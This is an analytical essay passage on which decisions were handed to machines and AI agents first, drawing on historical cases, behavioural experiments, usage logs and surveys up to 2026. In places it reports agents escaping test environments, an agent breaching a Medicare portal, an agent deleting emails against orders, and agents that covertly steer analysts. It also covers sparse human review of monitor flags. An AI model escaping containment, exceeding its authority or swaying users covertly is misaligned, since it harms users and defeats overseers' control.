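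The review between stages resembles the licensing of automatic landing, except that OpenAI reviews its own models. It has delayed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. But it has not published a target like one accident in 10 million landings, so outsiders can't easily tell how safe a model must be to pass. On the day OpenAI published these safeguards, California announced a lawsuit against the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to require safeguards.

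Australia is also trying to make safeguards compulsory. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that OpenAI notified the government too late and inadequately. It also found that officials' well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks weren't designed for a novel incident of this kind.

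In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The recommendations call for officials to consider compulsory incident reports but set no reporting rule or starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

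Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the agreement is nonbinding. An auditor can discover that a control exists only on paper, as Knight's $2 million limit did, but unlike the Air Registration Board, it can't stop a company from using a system unless someone gives it that power.

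### Comparing the delays

This table gives the time from a system's first serious failure to the first safeguard that addressed it. Some dates are approximate.

| System | In use from | Failure | Safeguard | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 1965 | None before the safeguard | Numerical target, early 1960s | Safeguard came first |
| Automated profiles in France | Before 1978 | No large failure known | Data protection law, 1978 | Safeguard came first |
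| Knight's router | By 2005 | August 2012 | Market access rule, July 2011 | Rule came 1 year earlier but failed |
| Patriot's automatic mode | 1991 | March 2003 | Limits on firing, April 2003 | Less than 0.1 |
| Fast trading in single shares | 2000s | May 2010 | Pauses, June 2010; price bands, April 2013 | 0.1; 2.9 |
| OpenAI's research models | By 2026 | July 2026 | New monitoring, August 2026 | 0.1 |
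| Portfolio insurance | Early 1980s | October 1987 | Market-wide halts, October 1988 | 1 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2013 | End of automatic fraud findings, 2015 | 1.8 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2015 | End of reliance on averaging alone, 2019 | About 4 |
| Airlines' biased flight displays | 1976 | By the early 1980s | Ban on bias, 1984 | Up to 8 |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 2026 | June 2026 | Planned regulator | 0.5 so far |

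Safeguards came soonest after sudden failures that powerful organisations could see. People across finance saw prices collapse in 2010, and the US Air Force had an obvious reason to restrict Patriot after it hit a friendly aircraft. A benefit claimant saw only their own letter and might not know that thousands of others had received the same false demand. High stakes for individuals therefore didn't guarantee a quick response.

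These eleven cases aren't a random sample, and the lag can change a great deal depending on which safeguard we count. For the flash crash, it is one month if we count the first pauses but almost three years if we count the price bands. A safeguard added quickly may also work poorly. Commanders added a check between the two Patriot shootings, and a misunderstanding about that check contributed to the second shooting.

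Safeguards that prevent failures, such as relays and reactor shutdowns, leave little trace, so the record probably makes early safeguards look rarer than they are. Researchers could find some of the missing cases in logs of blocked orders, abandoned automatic landings and models stopped during training.

Even a complete log could leave doubt about whether a safeguard worked. After 1988, American exchanges didn't halt trading market-wide until 27 October 1997. Traders may have sold less in the meantime because they trusted the halts to prevent another crash, or prices might not have fallen far enough to trigger one anyway. Soon after trading resumed, prices fell again and set off a second halt, perhaps because traders rushed to sell before another halt stopped them.

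## What people choose to delegate in experiments and surveys

In most of the cases so far, an organisation chose what to automate, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had little say. Psychologists and economists have asked individuals to choose between a machine and a person. They can change the stakes while keeping the machine's accuracy the same, which never happens in the historical record. In one experiment, people chose the machine less often for grave decisions, although this cost them money. Other experiments and surveys suggest that stakes matter less than how good people think the machine is.

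### The same odds in six settings

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and choose between an algorithm and human experts for one service. Three of the services could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather.

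In every case the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service they chose succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack in which the share of winning cards matched the success rate. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whatever the service.

Of the 72 students with a low-stakes service, 71% chose the algorithm, compared with 51% of the 71 with a high-stakes one. Chance would seldom produce a gap this large (p = 0.014), but with so few students the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

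The students chose the algorithm more often when the stakes were low. The usual reason for starting with low stakes is that nobody knows how often a machine fails, but these students knew. Under the adoption rule introduced earlier, higher stakes strengthen the case for whichever option makes fewer errors. A student who cared about the imaginary patients therefore had more reason to choose the algorithm for scans than for recipes, and one who cared only about the €4 should have chosen it for both. Filiz and colleagues call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people rejected the better option most often where mistakes would do the most harm.

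The students may not have believed the story. Computers have forecast the weather for decades, while driverless cars were still unusual in 2020, when the experiment took place. The cards guaranteed the odds of being paid, but students could still doubt a 70% success rate on the road. The grouping is also rough, since students rated choosing recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below criminal files at 8.7. However, the pattern also appeared in the students' own ratings, where each extra point of seriousness went with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm.

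A better test would vary the stakes within a single task. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Renier and others that varied how badly an algorithm's mistake hurt someone, for instance by wrongly denying them a job or a loan. Participants wanted the algorithm improved just as strongly whether the mistake was minor or serious, but this doesn't measure whether they would use it. *When it really matters*, a later laboratory experiment, found people less willing to use a visibly better algorithm for a particularly important decision. Higher stakes probably make individuals more reluctant to use algorithms, but the evidence comes from a few small experiments.

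### Dating advice and financial advice

People may also care about what kind of judgement a task seems to need. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments on this question. They report that four were online laboratory studies with about 1,400 people and two were field studies with more than 56,000.

In one field study, people saw adverts for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. The advert for algorithmic dating advice had a click rate of 0.5%, while the other three had rates between 1.6% and 2.1%. Low stakes can't explain why people were more willing to click on algorithmic financial advice than algorithmic dating advice, because bad financial advice can cost someone their savings, while bad dating advice usually wastes an evening. Castelo and colleagues attribute the difference to people trusting algorithms with tasks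 that seem objective and measurable. They also found that people relied on algorithms more when a task was familiar or had less serious consequences.

How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that more people clicked on the algorithmic dating advert when it said that numerical data was the best way to choose a partner. In another experiment, people relied less on an algorithm to predict a stock index if they had read that feelings drive share prices. The difference disappeared when they also read about algorithms that make art and recognise emotions. If a paragraph of text can change what people will delegate, their current preferences are a poor guide to the order in which they will accept machines over decades.

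Filiz and colleagues found no sign of this effect when they regrouped their six services by how much each needed human skills such as empathy. This may be because their students knew both success rates, while someone looking at an advert has to guess how good the advice is and may use the type of task as a clue.

### People who preferred the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In the first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could change their guess after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half were told it came from other people and half were told it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

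| Task | Participants | Average move towards "human" advice | Average move towards "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict whether two people would get on | 286 | 26% | 38% |

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically move to 149 after "human" advice and 152 after "algorithm" advice. In the first and third experiments, the difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Accurate guesses about weight or songs earned only a chance to win $10. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the matchmaking result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

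In another experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to see the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. But the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which reduced their accuracy.

These results are easier to reconcile with the German experiment if we consider who had the final say. Logg's participants received algorithmic advice they could ignore, while delegating in the German experiment meant handing over the whole service. The stakes were also trivial in all of Logg's tasks. But the matchmaking result still conflicts with the dating adverts. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites a suggestion by Castelo and colleagues that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. That can't be the whole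 explanation, since the German students were also deciding for others and many still refused.

Neither aversion to algorithms nor appreciation of them seems to be general. *In Praise of Computation* offered people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in many settings, and they were about equally divided. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions, some of them attributed to an algorithm, and found no systematic preference for human answers.

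Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that millions of Americans use dating sites that match people by algorithm, although people in experiments are wary of algorithmic dating advice. Patients' reluctance to use algorithms for medical decisions seems to have been more persistent. Both observations fit the idea that low-stakes decisions were automated first, but dating algorithms can also search millions of profiles, which no human matchmaker could do.

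### What people say they want delegated

Surveys can cover many more tasks than experiments. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks from American online workers. Each respondent rated one task on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, then chose one of four roles for AI, from none (1) to doing the task alone (4). No task averaged close enough to 4 to count as a preference for full automation. Respondents most often chose to have a person lead and the AI assist.

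How much respondents wanted to delegate correlated with their trust in the machine's ability at 0.52 to 0.59. The correlation with the harm a failure would do was no stronger than −0.11 and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Trust accounted for roughly 27% to 35% of the variation in people's answers, and potential harm for at most about 1%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because "I trust the AI to do this" and "I would let the AI do this" are nearly the same opinion.

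| Task | Trust in the machine's ability (1–5) | Preferred role for AI (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule an important business meeting | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Diagnose flu | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Diagnose cancer | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Read your child a bedtime story | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Serve on a jury | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Each figure is an average of about five answers, so small differences mean little. The two diagnoses differ mainly in their stakes, and people wanted less AI involvement in the more serious one, but they also thought the AI would be worse at it. Higher stakes may therefore reduce delegation partly by making people doubt the AI's ability. The bedtime story is a clearer exception to the pattern of delegating low-stakes tasks first. People rated it less risky than arranging the meeting but wanted to keep doing it themselves because they enjoyed it or found it meaningful.

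In a larger survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to take over tasks they did themselves. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks. For 46.1% of these, workers' average answer was above the middle of a five-point scale. Here too, workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28). They were also less keen to hand over tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs (−0.22).

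Among responses at or above the midpoint, 69% cited freeing up time for more valuable work. Nearly half cited repetitive work, and the same share cited better quality. These reasons fit an explanation based on volume and cost better than one based on low stakes, although dull and repetitive tasks are often low-stakes too.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate what AI could do, and these ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with workers' wishes. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the experts' ratings are out of date. The workers' wishes may have changed less, particularly for tasks they wanted to keep because they liked them.

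### Why firms say they automated

The US Census Bureau has instead asked firms why they adopted technologies they already used. Its 2019 Annual Business Survey sampled more than 300,000 firms and covered the years 2016 to 2018, before AI agents. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analyse the answers for AI, robots, other automatic equipment, specialised software and cloud computing.

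Firms' most common reason for adopting a technology was to improve quality or reliability. Firms that gave this reason employed 68% to 80% of the workers at firms using each technology. Firms that wanted to automate work done by people employed 66% of the workers at firms with robots and 54% at firms with AI. These figures give large firms more weight, and when every firm counts equally, only 40% of those with robots wanted to automate labour. In a later survey, covering 2020 to 2022, quality was again the most common reason for adopting AI, given by 45.8% of firms using it, while 50.8% of firms with robots wanted to automate labour (Census Bureau, 2025).

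The survey can't show whether firms care less about stakes than individuals do, because firms could choose their reasons only from a list: automating labour, upgrading old methods, improving quality, expanding their range of products, meeting standards, or "some other reason". A firm that had started with AI because mistakes would do little harm could tick only the last option. The list also left out saving money and producing more, so the survey can't show how common those motives were. American manufacturers could cite cost in 1991, and they ranked lower labour costs second to quality, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

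Firms may also prefer to talk about quality. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) warns that firms may be reluctant to report job cuts even in a confidential survey.

Concerns about safety and security had limited the use of AI at 6% of the firms that used it and 1% of those that didn't, while 17% of users and 7% of non-users said it was too expensive. About half of the non-users said that AI didn't apply to their business. This suggests that fear of harm seldom stopped firms from adopting AI, but some firms may have been unconcerned because they used it only for minor decisions. The survey would have put a bank that used AI to approve loans in the same category as a shop that used it to sort photographs.

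### When caution costs more than 40 cents

If individuals hold back on grave decisions and firms don't, the order of automation should depend on who decides and who bears the loss. These data make that plausible, but no participant made the same decision both as a customer and on behalf of a company. The German experiment counts against the simplest version of the idea, that people are cautious only when they would bear the loss themselves. A grave mistake would have cost the students no more than a trivial one, yet many still refused the algorithm.

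Participants gave up little by being cautious, however. The Australian officials who ran Robodebt didn't bear most of its losses either, but being cautious would have meant giving up most of the planned savings. Filiz and colleagues doubt that paying students €8 instead of €4 would have changed much. We can't tell from either payment what a manager would do with a budget to meet and a competitor that has already automated.

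Competition also makes the average preference less important. About half of the students with a grave service chose the algorithm. If half the firms in an industry did the same, the industry would have automated a grave decision early. If the machine was also cheaper or better, the other firms would come under pressure to follow, as stock market makers did. The most willing buyer therefore largely determines when a decision is first automated, unless a regulator or the customers can stop it. Customers do not always have a say, and airline passengers did not vote on the autopilot.

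Companies that build AI don't seem to follow workers' wishes closely either. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. The average number of start-ups per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted the task automated. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, though some of those occupations may employ few people.

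## Generative AI in usage logs and deployment surveys, 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell access to AI models can record what people actually delegate, because every request passes through the companies' computers. These logs, along with surveys of organisations that use AI, give a fairly detailed picture of which decisions people hand to language models and which they keep.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their files. The chatbots only advised, since their answers had no effect until someone used them. From 2025 agents edited the files themselves, and by 2026 agents were running the code and passing hours of work to other agents. An agent can act alone, but whether it does depends on the limits its user or maker sets.

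### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. The researchers could not read the customers' data because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify each call.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Although these figures seem to fit the stakes-first principle very well, most of the actions would probably have been minor even if people had delegated at random, as with the historical cases.

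The study also counts actions rather than jobs, which gives extra weight to work that takes many steps. A coding agent may open a dozen files, edit several and run the tests repeatedly, while an agent answering a customer may only look up an order and reply. If companies gave agents 100 coding jobs of 30 actions each and 900 customer enquiries of 3 actions each, coding would make up 10% of the jobs but 53% of the actions.

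Counting actions rather than jobs also makes irreversible work look rarer. If jobs average 30 calls and none includes more than one irreversible call, then the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible are spread across 24% of jobs. The 73% figure is probably too high as well, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

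Someone appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may also take on harder tasks. Complex tasks are usually harder to check, so on this evidence people supervised least where checking was hardest. But complexity isn't the same as stakes, since a faulty compiler does no harm until someone uses it.

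Claude also rated groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

| What the agent did | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked automatically that a computer system was working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Put bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests. This is better evidence for the stakes-first principle than the 0.8% figure, because it compares how much freedom agents had in more and less risky work. The ratings are rough, however. Claude couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades used real money, and a risk score of 2.2 would be too low for trades made with someone's savings.

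### What programmers decide and what they leave to Claude

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), but that rate doesn't measure how carefully they check.

Many users eventually stop approving each action. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from an advisory system to human-supervised automation. This fits the advice to give a machine more authority as people gain experience with it, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

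Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. For example, a shop owner who asks for a page where customers can book a repair would typically decide what the page should do and leave most decisions about how it works to Claude.

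A wrong plan usually wastes more than a wrong line of code, so this division fits the stakes-first principle. Ease of checking explains it about as well, because a test can show that the booking page is broken but not that customers would rather phone. An expert's prompt also led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice's. Experts may have delegated more because they could better judge the result, but they may also have described the job better.

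Anthropic's figures may exaggerate how much users decide. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code. Researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of the reasonable options, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it no more than about half the time. A log would still have recorded many of these choices as the analyst's.

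### Ten steps at a time

Anthropic's logs cover one company's models. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues instead questioned people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Not everyone answered every question.

These systems had little freedom. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Productivity was the main reason for building them, chosen by 80% of practitioners, while 72% chose saving staff time and only 12% chose reducing risk.

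Sixty-six percent of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which counts against a short decision window as the main reason for using agents. Unlike missile defence or market making, most of these jobs could have waited for an employee, and some teams ran their agents overnight. The teams interviewed said their agents were about ten times as fast as people, but the benefit was cheaper work and shorter queues rather than decisions that people could not have made in time.

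The interviews contain some of the most direct evidence for the stakes-first principle. Teams said they released agents to their own employees first because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could watch for them. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served mainly employees and 40% served customers. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through professional contacts and AI events, so the percentages may not apply to companies in general, though the teams' stated reason doesn't depend on them.

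Companies may since have become more cautious. In two surveys reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether agents could change live software without human review if the change passed automatic tests. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation allowed this or would within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%.

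Only 32% of the August group already allowed such changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. That survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. The participants were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and they differed between the two months, so the surveys can't show that any company changed its mind. There was a reason to do so, however, since 61% of August respondents whose organisations tested AI before release knew of a case in the past year where it had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

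### Who had the final word

The stakes vary much more across the following cases than across the calls in Anthropic's logs. The last column covers any legal duty to involve a person, not what the organisation chose to do.

| Example | Date | Who had the final word | Did the law require a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's customer service | February 2024 | The AI, unless the customer asked for an employee | No |
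| Nevada's unemployment appeals | Planned in 2024 | A human referee | It required an impartial hearing |
| Online orders through OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | The user | No |
| Medicare approvals in six states | January 2026 | A clinician, for refusals | Yes, for refusals |
| Utah's prescription renewals | January 2026 | The AI, after an initial check by doctors | Normally, but Utah made an exception |
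| Strikes on Iran using Maven | February 2026 | Military personnel, according to Anthropic's chief executive | Policy required human judgement |
| Email and purchases through OpenAI's Dots | September 2026 | Apparently the agent, within accounts the user connects | No |

Customer service was automated early, as expected if low-stakes decisions are automated first. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats, including questions about refunds. With that many chats, volume and cost could explain the choice equally well. Low stakes had made it easy to start, but the quality of service suffered, so Klarna began hiring people again in 2025.

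Personal agents gained authority more slowly. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites for people and was supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email. Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, can do both without waiting for a request. Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. The law was no obstacle, because since 1999 most American states have adopted an act under which software can make a contract even if no person reviews what it does.

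A low-stakes trial can miss problems that appear only in real use, as one user's experience with email shows. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It had followed this procedure for weeks in a trial on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction while compressing the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which recounts the case, also cites research in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

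Lenders had automated many credit decisions with statistical models decades earlier, so they had less reason to give a language model the final decision. American law also discourages this, because a lender that refuses an applicant must state its specific reasons. A scoring model's designers can work out which factors lowered a score, but the explanation a language model writes may not reflect the real cause of its answer. Language models are better suited to reading documents and drafting reports for the people or older models that decide.

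In health insurance, the law often treats approvals and refusals differently. Since January 2025, California law has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A Medicare programme that began in six states in January 2026 uses AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician must likewise confirm any refusal. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. As with reactor shutdowns, the machine may act alone on the decision that does less harm if it is wrong. However, Medicare pays the companies that run the screening a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to recommend refusals.

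Doctors use agents on their side of the insurance approval process. One team in Pan and colleagues' study had built an agent that prepared approval requests and obtained the approval for clinicians. Staff shortages made such paperwork attractive to automate, and mistakes in it are easier to correct than mistakes in treatment.

In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The trial excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders, and the AI could only renew a prescription that a clinician had already written. These limits closely follow the principle of automating low-stakes decisions first, although a wrong renewal can still do serious harm. The trial also needed an exception from the state's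 usual rules, which shows how much the law, rather than the technology, can determine when a decision is automated.

Government offices have mostly used language models to draft decisions. In 2024 Nevada, which had a backlog, planned to have Google's AI read the transcripts of unemployment appeals and recommend rulings for a referee to check. Michigan's MiDAS, by contrast, decided alone. Whether the referee's check protects claimants depends on how much time a referee with a backlog spends on each draft.

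### A target every 86 seconds

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. By 2026 Maven, now a Palantir system, was helping to select targets, and it reportedly ran Claude. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to a November article in Newsweek. That is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers could work at once and may have studied some targets long beforehand, so the rate doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them.

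One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

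The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify how long a person must spend on each target, and Maven is not a weapon. So, as with Patriot, the person officially making the decision may only be quickly accepting what is on the screen.

Which decisions came first depends on whether advice counts as automation. Armed forces were using language models to advise on one of the gravest possible decisions before most people could have an agent buy their groceries. Counting only systems that act alone excludes Maven and puts customer service first. The principle that low-stakes decisions are automated first describes who officially made the final decision much better than it describes where people began using AI.

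### Decisions inside AI companies

AI companies have unusual freedom to delegate their research to AI agents, since they build the agents themselves and few laws require a person to approve the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that companies have delegated most of the research work and much of the reviewing, and have delegated decisions the least.

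Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into Anthropic's shared codebase. People review very little of what the company's agents do. Each week, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI models filter and summarise the rest. People still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model.

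The order fits the principle that low-stakes decisions are automated first, with one large exception. Companies delegated review early, even though its stakes are high because it is how a company would find out that an agent was doing something dangerous. The volume of work explains this better than stakes do. Agents produce far more than employees could read, and a company would have to slow its agents down to have people check it all.

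The same pressure could lead people to automate the remaining decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person. If a project takes 100 hours and 80 of them are waiting, making the AI twice as fast saves 10 hours, while halving the wait saves 40. As agents get faster, waiting for human decisions takes up a larger share of the total time.

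Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues overstate how far automation has gone when they infer from this figure that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments. Under this definition, Claude has a great deal of autonomy in doing the work but no authority to release a model.

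Google's figures suggest that people there remain more involved. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI wrote three-quarters of the company's new code by April, subject to engineers' approval. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's account of the report, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the code while people take part in most of the changes, so the share of code it writes is a poor measure of who is in charge.

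The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The interview was published on 29 November, so the situation may have changed since October. Alternatively, AI may have helped without making progress measurably faster.

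### Why coding led

By September 2026, coding agents were opening more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, up from 17% in March (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and it doesn't affect the program until someone merges it into the shared code.

This arrangement fits the stakes-first principle. A terrible proposal from an agent does almost no harm, because a programmer can decline it. Some teams let agents do no more than propose changes. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a system that sorts reported problems, plans the fixes and writes them overnight, but leaves the merging to people. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) similarly advises programmers to ask what checks would justify each level of autonomy.

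The human check before merging catches only some mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' would. About 70% of the fixes to an agent's work came from the same agent, so mistakes were often easy to repair, at least when someone noticed them.

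Low stakes can't explain why agents were used more for coding than for other harmless work, though. Sending meeting reminders and booking restaurants are also low-stakes, but they appear much less often in Anthropic's logs. Coding had three other advantages as a use for agents: programmers can check code by running it, their time is expensive, and the people building agents were programmers themselves.

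How much freedom people gave agents probably depended most on how easily they could check the work. Anthropic argues that people can trust a coding agent sooner because they can test its work, whereas checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Ease of checking would also explain why programmers, as they gained experience, let agents work for longer. The longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

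Coding agents were especially valuable to AI companies, which gave them a reason to start with code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, so a better coding agent also helps the company build its next model, while even a perfect restaurant-booking agent would not.

Familiarity is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. People in other occupations used Claude Code almost as successfully as those in software jobs. Among sessions that produced code, Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 34% of those run by software workers and 29% of those run by everyone else. The tool would therefore have worked for many people who weren't yet using it, although some of them may have had no need for a program.

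Coding's lead also depends on what we count. Pan and colleagues counted systems rather than actions, and let each system belong to several fields. Technology came first at 48%, followed by finance and banking at 44% and corporate services at 42%. Banks and office managers had apparently started using agents at about the same time as programmers, but for work that takes fewer steps and accounts for much less of the activity in the logs.
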